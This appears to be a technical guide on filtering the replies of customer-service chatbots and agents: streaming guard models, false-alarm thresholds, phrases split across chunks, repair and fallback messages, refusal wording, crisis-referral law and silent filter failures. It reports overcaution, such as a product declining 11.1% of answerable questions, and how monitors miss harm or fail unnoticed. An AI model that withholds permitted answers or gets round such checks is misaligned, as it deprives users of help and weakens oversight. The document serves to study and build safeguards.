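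The authors all work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product answered the fewest canary questions. They published their logs and acknowledge that 18 questions are too few to separate their product from OpenAI's. Google's product answered clearly more of the canary questions than either, even though its instructions included a way to decline and CustomGPT.ai's did not. CustomGPT.ai's product also withheld answers it could have given, declining 11.1% of all questions although the knowledge base could answer 98.2% of them.

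Before the model writes anything, an application can also test whether the retrieved text is enough to answer the question. Parchiev and colleagues added this test and a grounding check on the finished answer to an assistant that answers questions from stored conversations, using GPT-5.4-mini as the checker. The accuracy of delivered answers rose from 62.4% to 79.3%, but the assistant withheld 35.9% of its answers. Out of every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 38 to 13, and right answers fell from about 62 to 51.

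## Checking a reply while it is still being written

Chatbot users expect text to appear almost at once, but a filter can't judge a whole reply until the model has finished it. *Working with Streaming Output*, part of the manual for NVIDIA's filtering software, reports a test with 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first text arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it.

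An operator can check the finished reply, every token, or every sentence. A check on the finished reply has all the context and takes one call, but the user sees nothing until the check ends. A check on every token can stop the model mid-sentence, but half a sentence is often hard to judge. For example, "To get the discount without a death in the family, you" could continue with instructions for fraud or with "would have to lie to us". Checking every sentence is a compromise. The program holds each sentence back briefly and shows it once it has passed.

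### SentGuard's buffer and its cost in time

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, describe a guard model with 4 billion parameters that works this way:

1. The model writes into a hidden buffer until it reaches a punctuation mark.
2. SentGuard checks the question and everything written so far, including the new sentence. Meanwhile the model carries on with the next one.
3. If the verdict is safe, the program shows the sentence. Otherwise it stops the model, and the user never sees that sentence.

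The time to the end of the reply depends on the number of tokens *N*, the number of sentences *M*, the time *D* that one check takes, and the model's speed *v* in tokens per second:

- One final check: *T* = *N*/*v* + *D*
- A check after each sentence, with the model paused: *T* = *N*/*v* + *MD*
- A check after each sentence, in parallel with the writing: *T* = *N*/*v* + (*M* − 1)*Δ* + *D*, where *Δ* = max(0, *D* − (*N*/*M*)/*v*)

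*Δ* is the part of a check's duration that the user has to wait for. It is zero whenever the model takes longer to write a sentence than SentGuard takes to check one. The last check always adds its full *D*, because the model has no more sentences to write while it runs.

The average reply in the team's tests has 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and a check takes 36 milliseconds. If the model writes 50 tokens per second, the reply takes 160/50 = 3.2 seconds to write. Each sentence has 10 tokens and takes 0.2 seconds, much longer than a check, so *Δ* is 0.

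| | First text appears | Reply is complete |
|---|---|---|
| One final check | 3.24 s | 3.2 + 0.036 = 3.24 s |
| Checks with pauses | 0.2 + 0.036 = 0.24 s | 3.2 + 16 × 0.036 = 3.78 s |
| Checks in parallel | 0.24 s | 3.2 + 0 + 0.036 = 3.24 s |

Parallel checks therefore cost the user almost nothing here. They start to cause delays when the model writes 10 tokens in less than 36 milliseconds, which is about 278 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second the formula gives a total delay of 107 milliseconds. (The paper reports 102.5, which is what 14 waits between sentences would give instead of 15.)

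The formulas use the average time for a check, so they leave out slow calls and network delays. At 50 tokens per second, the 0.2 seconds between checks leaves plenty of room for both, and Uber's Persona Guardrail would also fit in that time. The added computation is a bigger concern. SentGuard processes the reply from the beginning at each check, so its 16 checks cover 10 + 20 + … + 160 = 1,360 tokens instead of 160, unless the operator's software saves and reuses the earlier work.

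Ten tokens is short for a sentence, but SentGuard also ends "sentences" at commas and at the periods in abbreviations and decimal numbers. It would split a refund of "C$650.88" after the decimal point and check the cents separately.

### How early SentGuard catches unsafe replies

Most guard models are trained on complete replies, so a partial reply is unlike their training data. Yu and colleagues built a training set called StreamSafe, with about 62,000 complete and partial conversations. For an unsafe reply, the labels change from safe to unsafe at the sentence where the first clear evidence of harm appears. Adding the partial conversations to the training data raised the share of unsafe replies that the guard model SentGuard caught within two sentences from 61% to 89% on WildGuardTest, a public test set.

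The team compared SentGuard with other guard models and with two general models that simply received instructions to judge the text. The table gives averages over the same five test sets:

| Model | Unsafe replies caught within two sentences | Safe replies flagged at any point | F1 on complete replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% | 88.7% |
| WildGuard | 80.1% | 22.3% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, for complete replies | 77.9% | 18.5% | 88.5% |
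| Qwen3Guard, for single tokens | 69.6% | 9.3% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.3% | 17.8% | 86.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 58.1% | 11.5% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.6% | 9.0% | 78.7% |

SentGuard is barely better than Qwen3Guard or WildGuard on complete replies. Its advantage is on fragments, which it was specially trained to handle. One of the five test sets is StreamSafe's own, but SentGuard also had a large lead on WildGuardTest, where the next best models caught 71% within two sentences.

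The two-sentence count starts at the beginning of the reply, even when the harm begins later. A guard therefore gets credit for flagging a harmless opening if the reply later becomes unsafe. On one test set, SentGuard flagged 96% of the unsafe replies after one sentence. SentGuard is instructed to judge only the reply, but with so little text to go on, it may well be basing its verdict on the question.

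The false alarms would be a problem for an airline. If SentGuard flagged 7.4% of the 9,900 acceptable replies in the first section's invented day, it would block more than 730 of them, compared with 198 for the filter in that example. The rate should be lower on baggage questions, since these test sets concentrate on sensitive subjects. But the rate varied across the test sets, from 4.5% to 15.2%.

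### More checks, more false alarms

Checking a reply repeatedly makes a false block more likely, just as extra claims do in a grounding check. If each check independently has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a safe text, the chance of at least one false alarm in 16 checks is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. With a check on each of 160 tokens, it is about 80%.

The real increase is smaller than this, because each check covers nearly the same text as the one before, so the mistakes aren't independent, but it can still be large. Qwen3Guard's version for complete replies had an F1 score of 95.3% on StreamSafe when it was given whole replies, but when it was given the same replies sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point.

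An operator should therefore choose the threshold for the whole series of checks. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count a false alarm if the score of a safe reply falls below the threshold at any step. (In their setup a high score means safe.) To set the threshold, the operator runs the guard over a sample of labelled safe replies and writes down the lowest score that each one receives. With *n* such replies and an accepted false-alarm rate *ε*, the threshold can go up as long as

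(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*

where *k* is the number of safe replies in the sample that it would flag. With 199 replies and a 5% limit, *k* can be at most 9, so the operator sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest of the 199 scores. The limit has the same conditions as the conformal guarantee for grounding.

This limits false alarms but can't make the guard better at finding harm. Schirmer and colleagues caught nearly all the unsafe replies in one dataset with a guard trained to judge partial replies. On another dataset, they used Llama Guard to check conversations after each of the model's turns and caught fewer than 80%. They also used the same threshold at every step, although scores may be systematically lower near the beginning of a reply, when the guard has little text to judge.

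Another remedy is to act only after two unsafe verdicts in a row. In the example with 160 independent checks, this reduces the chance of a false alarm from 80% to about 1.6%. The real gain is smaller, because a guard that misclassifies a sentence is likely to do so again one token later. The user may also see one more token of a bad reply.

### Predicting where a reply is heading

A guard that waits for clear evidence of harm will often act only after the user has seen some of the harmful text. *FreoStream* (2026) points out that guards working token by token can't see the rest of the reply. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) address this by training a guard, StreamGuard, to estimate how harmful the rest is likely to be.

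To make the training data, they cut replies off at many points and had four language models each write four continuations of every fragment. Qwen3Guard scored the 16 completed replies from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and the average became the target for that fragment. If 12 of the continuations of "To get the discount without a death in the family, you" explained how to forge a certificate and scored 1, and the other four scored 0, the target would be 0.75. The fragment "The" would get a low target even if the reply it came from turned out to be harmful, because most continuations of "The" are harmless. Anthropic's first reply classifier, by contrast, learned to predict the label of the complete reply from every fragment of it.

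StreamGuard doesn't write any continuations when it runs. It reads the text so far and outputs one number, and the guards that the team timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The team tested the largest version, with 8 billion parameters, on 813 unsafe replies, using the rule of two verdicts in a row:

| | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms on harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
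| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard, for single tokens (strict mode) | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

"On time" means before the end of the first unsafe sentence, because the labels don't mark the exact word where the harm begins. The user could have read most of that sentence by then. The false alarms come from a separate set of harmless replies that resemble answers to dangerous questions.

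Kavumba and colleagues also tried using the worst of the 16 continuations as the target instead of the average. StreamGuard then stopped 95.1% of unsafe replies on time, but false alarms rose to 6.8%. With either target, a forecasting guard sometimes blocks a reply for something the model never wrote. An employee who reviews the log will then find a harmless fragment and can't tell from it whether the guard was right.

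### Phrases that fall between two pieces

A program that checks a reply piece by piece can miss a match that starts in one piece and ends in the next. Suppose the airline blocks the phrase "tell me your password". If one piece ends with "tell me your pass" and the next begins with "word", neither piece contains the whole phrase.

The usual remedy is to overlap the pieces. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the company's filter works on pieces of 200 tokens by default and carries the last 50 over to the next check. The second check covers tokens 151 to 400, but the user then receives only tokens 201 to 400, so nothing appears twice. For a list of fixed phrases, an overlap one character shorter than the longest phrase is enough.

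No fixed overlap is long enough for a regular expression that allows any amount of text between two words. The filter has to store how far it has got in each pattern, as the Aho-Corasick algorithm stores its current position. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a filter that does this for rules made of two regular expressions, both of which have to match somewhere in the reply. The filter updates its record with each new piece before releasing that piece, and withholds the piece that completes a match.

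A whole-word rule can wrongly match the start of an unfinished word. For example, one piece of the reply may end with "ass" and the next begin with "istance". Frost's filter treats a match at the very end of the text as provisional and drops it if the word continues. But if a provisional match completes a rule, the filter blocks without waiting for the next letter. An operator could avoid these false blocks by holding back the last word until a space or punctuation mark follows it.

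The filter could also rescan the whole reply so far after every piece, which would find the same matches. Frost's two versions of the program, in Python and TypeScript, agreed with such a rescan in all of about 200,000 test cases. Rescanning is slow when the pieces are small. A text of 16,384 characters in pieces of 64 needs 256 scans, which cover 2.1 million characters. Frost measured 97 milliseconds for the rescans and 30 for the filter with a memory. With pieces of 512 characters, rescanning was faster, at 12 milliseconds against 29, because ordinary regular-expression software is highly optimised.

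A filter that catches every match may still act too late if it has already released the start of the blocked text. Suppose it checks a reply token by token and stops the model just before the last digit of a 16-digit payment card number. The user has the first fifteen digits and can calculate the last one with the Luhn formula. A filter for card numbers should hold back every digit until it is clear that the sequence isn't a card number.

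### Grounding and relevance in a fragment

A grounding check can work on one sentence at a time if the checker also gets the earlier sentences, which it needs to identify what words like "that" or "it" refer to. The check has to use the minimum rule, because one claim below the threshold is enough to block the reply whatever follows, while an average can't be calculated until all the claims have been written.

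Later text can also change the meaning of earlier text. If the airline makes an exception for customers whose relative dies during their trip, the reply "You can apply after flying, but only if the death happened during your trip" is correct. A program that cuts at commas would first check "You can apply after flying", which contradicts the general rule on the page, and would block the reply. For grounding checks, it is safer to cut only at the ends of full sentences, even if the text appears a little later.

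Relevance is even harder to check while a reply is being written, because early sentences can look irrelevant by themselves. A reply to the bereaved customer might begin with condolences and explain what a bereavement fare is before answering her question, so a filter can't reject the reply until it has seen the end. AWS's own check passes a reply if even one piece of it is relevant, so AWS warns that with streaming, the check may mark an irrelevant reply only after the user has received all of it. The operator has to choose between waiting for the whole reply and accepting that this check will sometimes come too late. An airline can probably tolerate a late check, because an answer to the wrong question is usually easy to recognise, unlike a wrong refund rule.

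### Showing text before the check

Some products let the operator show text before checking it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In the default mode, the filter holds each piece of text until it has been checked. In the other, which doesn't support masking, the filter sends each piece immediately, checks it in the background and blocks only what follows a violation. For its agents, AWS checks every 50 characters, which is shorter than most sentences, unless the operator changes the interval, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*. A longer interval means fewer calls.

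OpenAI's filtering software waits by default until every check is complete, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that the faster option may briefly show text that breaks the policy. NVIDIA sends the text first by default. It checks text in 200-token pieces, so the user would receive all of a 160-token reply before the first check ran. NVIDIA's speed test also sent text before checking it, so the 0.55 seconds it measured is the wait for unchecked text. If the operator switches to checking first but keeps the 200-token pieces, a model that writes 50 tokens per second needs 4 seconds to fill the first one.

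### Taking text back

An application can still remove text that is already on the screen if a filter finds a violation in it. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek did this with subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek began to write about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then deleted the answer and offered to talk about something else. When a user asked about the photograph of a man in front of a row of tanks, the reply broke off after the words "during the Tiananmen", as quoted in PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025).

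Other replies disappeared only after they were complete. In *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, Li (2025) tested the chatbot in Chinese and English for the German broadcaster DW. In English, it wrote 662 words on whether Taiwan is a sovereign state and deleted them seconds later. It also deleted a 677-word answer on the camps in Xinjiang and an 800-word answer on Tibet, each about two seconds after finishing. The timing suggests that a filter checked the finished reply, perhaps in addition to checking it during the writing, but these reports don't establish how the filter worked.

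Readers can still remember text, or have a screenshot of it, after it is removed from the screen. Li's article quotes several passages that DeepSeek had deleted, including the terms "mass detention" and "forced assimilation" from the answer on Xinjiang, and advises people who use the chatbot in English to save their answers quickly. A bereaved customer who reads that she can claim the discount after her trip may go straight to the booking page and never see the correction.

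Withdrawal also works only where the operator controls the display. An airline can delete a message in its own app, but not words that a voice assistant has already spoken or a text message that has reached the customer's phone. Even in the app, the airline also has to delete the reply from the conversation history sent to the model with the next question, or the model may repeat the withdrawn offer.

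## What the user receives when a reply is blocked

When a filter blocks a reply, or withdraws one already on the screen, the customer still needs an answer. The operator can respond in six ways, which differ mainly in how much of the model's draft they keep.

Suppose the draft to the bereaved customer reads: "We offer reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. You can apply within 90 days of buying your ticket, even if you've already flown." The retrieved page supports the first sentence and contradicts the second. The options below start with the one that keeps the most of the draft:

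| Option | What the customer reads |
|---|---|
| Mask a term | We offer reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. You can apply within [removed] of buying your ticket, even if you've already flown. |
| Repair a claim | We offer reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. You can't claim one after your trip. |
| Try again with the fault named | I'm sorry for your loss. We do have a bereavement fare, but you can't claim it after you've travelled, so please ask for it before you fly. |
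| Generate a safe reply | Our bereavement page explains who can get a reduced fare and when to apply. Here is the link. |
| Send a fixed message | This chat can't answer that question. You can read our fare rules here or call us. |
| Hand over | I'm connecting you with a colleague who handles bereavement fares. |

Masking doesn't help here because removing the number still leaves the sentence wrong. It works when the fault is confined to one item that can be removed, such as another passenger's phone number. In a retry, the model answers the original question again, whereas a safe reply has to avoid the disputed point.

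### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a claim

Repair seems the best of the six, since the customer keeps everything that was right. At Leiden University, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared three repair methods in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They trained a detector on RAGTruth, the dataset of replies in which people marked the unsupported words, and ran it on 2,700 test replies. It flagged 916, of which 740 contained something unsupported and 176 were clean, according to the human labels. The detector missed another 203 faulty replies, which never reached the repair stage.

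The repair worked like this:

1. A program split the 916 replies into 7,926 claims by fixed rules.
2. A language model, the verifier, compared each claim with the source text. Its score was the probability of answering "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".
3. The 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5 went to repair. One version deleted them all. Another replaced each claim with the fragment of the source that shared the most words with it. The last had a smaller model rewrite the claim.
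4. A gate rejected any replacement that contained a number, date or name missing from the source, and the verifier scored the edited text again. If a rewrite failed, the program tried source text instead, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim.

In one example, the source contained the sentence "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison" but no arrest date. The reply was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." Deletion removed the whole claim, including the correct part about prison. The second version replaced the claim with the source's sentence, and the rewriting model produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

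Three other language-model runs then judged whether each complete reply still contained unsupported content:

| | Untouched | Deleted | Replaced by source text | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
| Judged faulty by Qwen | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Judged faulty by Llama | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Judged faulty by Gemma | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

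All three judges ranked the methods in the same order. Deletion removed the most errors and the most text, and rewriting removed the least of both. But the judges' estimates of how many faulty replies remained differed widely. Gemma marked nearly every reply as faulty. Of the 176 replies that people had marked clean, it rated only 2.3% clean before any repair, compared with 25.6% for Qwen and 21.6% for Llama. Qwen's larger improvements are also somewhat suspect, because the same Qwen model was the verifier that chose which claims to repair.

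Deletion has an advantage in a test like this because a shorter reply gives a judge less to object to. An empty reply would score perfectly, as it did under the conformal guarantee. "Text kept" is just as crude a measure. In a restaurant description, the program replaced an unsupported claim about the ambience with a sentence calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming", and the replacement counted as kept text. Nobody asked human readers which version they preferred, so the study can't show which kind of repair an operator should choose.

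The verifier was the weakest part. On the 6,921 claims that the team could match to the human labels, it caught 86% of the unsupported ones, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. Lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raised that share to just 46%. As a result, the program edited 83.5% of the 176 clean replies, and deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each edited reply. Some of these edits may have removed errors that the human labellers missed, but it seems unlikely that most did.

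The verifier was least certain on question answering, the task closest to the airline's. Half of the claims there scored below about 0.56, so many were close to the threshold. The verifier sent 49.6% of question-answering claims to repair, compared with 34.3% of claims in summaries.

Deleting a correct claim can make the rest of a reply false. Suppose the airline accepts bereavement fare applications after a flight only if the death happened during the trip, and the draft reads: "You can apply after flying. This is only possible if the death happened during your trip." If the verifier wrongly rejects the second sentence, deleting it leaves the same false promise that Air Canada's chatbot made. A filter therefore has to check the repaired reply as a whole, even if every remaining claim has already passed.

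### A limit on retries

An operator can combine the options in one procedure, which begins with the smallest change and ends with a message that needs no model:

```
draft = write(question, evidence)

for next_step in [edit, try_again, safe_reply, stop]:
    result = filter(draft, question, evidence)

    if result is PASS:          return draft
    if result is NO_VERDICT:    return OUTAGE_MESSAGE
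    if result needs a person:   return HANDOVER
    if next_step is stop:       return FIXED_MESSAGE[result.cause]

    draft = next_step(draft, question, evidence, result.fault)
```

Here `edit` stands for masking or repair. The procedure writes at most three replacement drafts and runs the filter at most four times. The fault it reports to the model should be specific: "The draft says the customer can claim after flying, but the page excludes claims after travel." Without this detail, the model may well repeat the mistake, because it is answering the same question from the same evidence. The application can also switch to a different model, which Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists alongside retrying as a way to respond when Claude stops.

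The limit matters for safety as well as for speed. Each retry is another chance for the filter to make a mistake. On the invented day in the first section, the filter missed 20 of 100 unacceptable replies. If the model kept writing bad drafts and each had an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that one of them reached the customer would be

1 − 0.8² = 36% after two checks, and 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% after four.

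Real drafts resemble each other, so the checks aren't independent, and telling the model what was wrong should improve later drafts. Retries also make it less likely that a good reply is lost to a false block. If the filter wrongly blocks a good reply 2% of the time, it would block two in a row 0.04% of the time, assuming independence. One retry is probably enough for a refund question, because passing a bad reply is expensive and each attempt adds a few seconds to the customer's wait.

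### Why a generated fallback needs its own check

A "safe" reply comes from the same kind of model that wrote the bad one. Told to decline politely, it might write "I can't say whether the 90 days after your trip still apply", which repeats half of the error. Or it might promise that a colleague will call within the hour when the airline has no such service. The Leiden study gives a rough idea of how often rewrites fail. The gate rejected 773 of the model's 1,686 rewrites (46%), though some of those were probably fine, given the verifier's precision.

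A fixed fallback message can skip the filter because people read it before it went live. It has to skip the filter, or the filter may block it. For example, a blocklist of legal terms would stop a message that tells the customer where to send a legal complaint.

In Google Cloud's agent builder, the operator chooses one of the last three options in the table for each guardrail: a generated reply, a fixed message or a handover. Google supplies default instructions for generated replies, and the operator can replace them. The manual doesn't specify whether a generated reply passes through the guardrails again. An operator can test this by writing instructions that make the reply contain a blocked word and checking whether it is blocked.

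Kore.ai, another company that sells software for customer-service agents, sets the fallback separately for each feature. Kore.ai's *Guardrails* describes a feature in which a model only rephrases a message that a person wrote. If the filter blocks the new wording, the customer gets the original, which is about as good as a fallback can be. When an agent writes its own replies, there is no original to send, so the software can report a failure or jump to another step in the conversation. The default step is the end of the dialogue. An airline should change that default, because a blocked reply could otherwise end the chat with a grieving customer.

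### Handing over

Human review gives the greatest confidence in a reply but takes the most time, so AWS advises operators to reserve it for the most critical replies and to train the reviewers well. On the invented day, the filter blocked 278 replies, seven in ten of which were good. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take 46 hours, or a full working day for about six people.

The airline could instead show an employee the question, the draft, the evidence and the reason for the block, with buttons to send or edit the draft. At 30 seconds each, 278 decisions take a little over two hours. The customer also doesn't have to explain her grandmother's death a second time. This only works while an employee is on duty, so the airline needs a fixed message for the night, such as an offer to reply by e-mail.

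If the conversation goes to another agent instead, that agent's replies need a filter too. The operator also has to stop two agents from handing the same customer back and forth.

### How people react to refusals

In one experiment, people much preferred a vague answer to a refusal. For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people in the United States, who each rated eight replies on scales from 1 to 7. The questions sounded harmless, but participants had to imagine a motive for asking each one. When the question was how to light a fire without matches, they imagined they were either preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence of a crime.

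GPT-4o had written five replies to each question in advance. One was a full answer and one a flat refusal. Another refused and gave a reason, and another refused and offered related information, which the team calls redirection. The last type, "partial compliance", was a vague answer that left out anything specific and never mentioned refusing. Every participant saw four full answers and one reply of each other type. The averages follow from the team's published regression:

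| Reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

Giving a reason made a flat refusal seem much more transparent and somewhat less annoying. The full answer did best on every measure. The partial answer came second, ahead of all three open refusals, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it as a design principle. That would be bad advice for an airline, because the partial answers were deliberately vague without any indication of this. Participants still rated them slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason, presumably because they couldn't tell that anything was missing. A customer who gets a pleasant, general paragraph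 about bereavement fares may believe she has her answer and buy the ticket. A partial reply that gives the supported facts and says what it leaves out would avoid this, but the experiment didn't include one.

The published numbers don't support the team's further conclusion that people with a harmful motive react worse to refusals than people with a harmless one. Each participant had either harmful or harmless requests refused, so the design can't separate the effect of the motive from the effect of a mistaken refusal. Adding up the coefficients gives a satisfaction score for flat refusals about 0.7 points higher with a harmful motive than with a harmless one, and nearly equal scores for partial answers. People seem to mind a refusal more when they did nothing to deserve it, which is the case for most customers who meet a false block.

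The participants were playing a role, had no money or travel plans at stake, and saw one reply at a time. The refusals also concerned safety, not missing evidence. Real refusals don't fit the five types as neatly either. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) finds that they often mix moral language, references to policy and safer alternatives, though it classifies the wording of models' refusals and doesn't test how users react. Still, the result on explanations fits several earlier user studies, which *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarizes as showing that people generally prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives.

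How often users see a refusal may matter as much as its wording. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that users may take an occasional refusal as caution and repeated ones as incompetence. It also raises the possibility that a few refusals make the system's other answers seem more trustworthy. That added trust would be undeserved if most of the filter's blocks were mistakes.

### One message for each cause

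Many products send the same sentence whatever went wrong, usually some form of "Sorry, I can't help with that." Compare it with separate messages for three different causes:

| Cause | Message |
|---|---|
| No evidence | I couldn't find a rule on our website about deaths during a trip. I can connect you with someone who can check. |
| Forbidden topic | This chat can't advise on court claims. Our complaints team can, at this link. |
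| Filter outage | We can't check answers about refunds right now. Please try again in ten minutes or call us. |

The customer's best next step depends on why the reply was blocked. Trying again later helps only if the cause was an outage. If the topic is forbidden, she will get the same refusal tomorrow, and if the documents don't cover her case, she needs a person. A general reply such as "I can't help with that" leaves her unable to tell which applies, and if she asked about an exception, she might wrongly conclude that none exists.

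The application needs to know why a reply was blocked to choose the right message, and some filters provide that information. Kore.ai records which guardrail blocked the text and whether it was checking the input or the output. According to Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, when a classifier stops a Claude model partway through a reply, the application gets a refusal code and the text written so far but no message for the user, so the operator has to supply one. Another version of Anthropic's format adds a broad category, such as "cyber", and a one-line explanation.

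Explaining why a reply was blocked can reveal too much. If the message names the word that triggered a blocklist, users learn which word to avoid. The message can also leak the blocked content, as when an airline's agent says, "I can't show you the booking of another passenger on your flight with the same surname." The airline can avoid both problems by naming the topic and leaving out the exact term, the score and the threshold. Honest customers only need to know where to go next. Withholding the details won't stop a determined user for long, because repeated attempts reveal roughly where the boundary is.

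The guard model's explanation may also be wrong. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can cite rules that aren't in its policy, so an operator shouldn't pass a guard's reasoning on to customers. The message also shouldn't accuse anyone. When seven of every ten blocks are false, "Your request appears to involve fraud" would insult mostly innocent people. The message is better worded as the company's limitation, because an output filter flags a fault in the company's own draft.

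### A referral required by law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companion chatbot operators to have a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or crisis text line. The law covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship with the user. An operator may let such a chatbot talk to users only if the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include the notification, and the operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

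The duty to refer depends on what the user writes, so the operator has to check the user's messages as well as the model's replies. A filter that checks only replies would miss a desperate message that the model answered blandly. A fixed text is the safest way to give the referral, because a model could get the phone number wrong. The text also has to bypass any blocklist that contains the word "suicide".

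From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made in the previous calendar year, without any information that identifies users. The count won't include people who should have received a referral but didn't. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

A second law, signed on 10 September 2026, keeps this referral and adds stricter rules for users under 18, most of which apply from July 2027. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text of the law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), doesn't always require this. An operator that finds a credible and imminent threat must do at least one of two things: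 notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that could seriously endanger the child, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

Neither law covers the airline, because the definition of a companion chatbot excludes bots used only for customer service. But an agent that handles bereavement fares will eventually talk to someone in despair, and a fixed message with a crisis number takes almost no work to add.

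### When the filter itself fails

A filter that times out has found nothing wrong with the reply, but it hasn't found the reply acceptable either. Algolia's product passes such replies. Whether that is sensible depends on how common bad replies are and what each mistake costs. If a share *p* of replies is unacceptable, blocking everything is the cheaper choice when

*p* × (cost of a bad reply) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of blocking a good one).

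On the invented day, *p* is 1%, so blocking is worthwhile if a bad reply does more than 99 times as much harm as blocking a good one. A wrong answer about baggage size may well do less harm than that. A wrong answer about refunds could cost the airline several hundred dollars, and if 5% of refund answers are wrong, the threshold falls from 99 to 19. During an outage, the airline can therefore let baggage answers through and block refund answers.

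In an hour with average traffic, the airline sends about 417 replies. Passing them all unchecked lets through about four bad ones instead of one, while blocking them all leaves more than 400 customers without a good answer. One intermediate option is to keep using a blocklist, which runs inside the application and still works when a guard model on another server doesn't. In place of a grounding check, the application could show the relevant passage from the retrieved page instead of the model's answer.

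AWS suggests putting a disclaimer before a doubtful reply instead of withholding it. The disclaimer may not protect the airline, however tempting it is during an outage, because neither the tribunal in *Moffatt* nor the Munich court made users responsible for checking what they were told.

A filter can also fail without anyone noticing. Mulakkayala and colleagues warn that when part of a program never starts, its records can look the same as if it had found no work. One of their own detectors had a normal-looking training record but returned empty output for all 20 examples they inspected. If a program treats an empty verdict as "no fault found", such a filter lets every reply through and the dashboard shows no violations. The code should therefore accept only an explicit "pass" and treat everything else as "no verdict". An operator can also send the filter a known bad reply every few minutes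 and raise an alarm if it passes.

### What goes into the conversation history

A language model doesn't store the conversation, so the application sends it the earlier messages with each new question. The operator therefore has to decide what that history contains after a reply is blocked.

A blocked draft, like a withdrawn reply, shouldn't stay in the conversation history. If it does, the model could repeat the draft's incorrect 90-day rule when the customer asks "So how do I apply afterwards?", and the filter would have to catch the same error again. If the application removes the whole exchange, the model won't understand a follow-up such as "Why won't you tell me?" The simplest rule is to store what the customer saw, which is her question and the fallback reply. The application can add a short note for the model, such as "The policy excludes claims after travel", so that the next answer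 starts from the correct fact.

A specific fallback is also better for the rest of the conversation. After a generic "I can't help with that", the model may treat the whole subject of bereavement fares as off limits and refuse a harmless question about who counts as immediate family.

According to Anthropic, after a classifier stops Claude, the application must either clear the history or remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, which may be the customer's own message. Otherwise the refusals continue. Clearing the history is the easy solution for a chatbot that only talks, but an agent's history also contains the results of its tools. If an airline's agent has already issued a refund and the application deletes the record, the model may issue the refund again.

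The operator should still save the blocked draft in a separate log, together with the evidence, the verdict and the fallback reply, so that someone can check whether the block was right. The log may contain the card numbers and private details that the filter kept from the customer, so the operator should limit who can read it and how long entries stay in it.

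## What a filter on the final reply misses when the agent acts

Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent to refund a cancelled flight. The agent looks up the booking, calls the refund tool and receives confirmation that C$650.88 is going back to her card. It drafts the reply "Your refund is on its way." But the airline has a rule against promising refunds, so the filter replaces that draft with "I cannot help with that."

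The refund has gone through, but the customer now believes it hasn't. She may phone the airline and get a second refund from an employee, or ask her bank to reverse the original payment. The filter ran after the tool had issued the refund, so it could change only the reply.

### A record of completed actions

To report the refund correctly, the application needs a record of the agent's actions that doesn't depend on the blocked draft. The program that runs the tools can keep one. It makes an entry before it sends the refund request and updates the entry when the payment system answers. If the filter then blocks the reply, the application fills in a fixed message from the record:

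| Refund in the record | Fallback reply |
|---|---|
| Completed | We have refunded C$650.88 to your card. For anything else about this booking, please call us. |
| Failed | Your refund did not go through. Please call us so that we can arrange it. |
| No answer yet | We have requested your refund but don't have confirmation yet. Please don't request it again. We will e-mail you. |

Like other fixed fallback messages, these have to bypass the filter.

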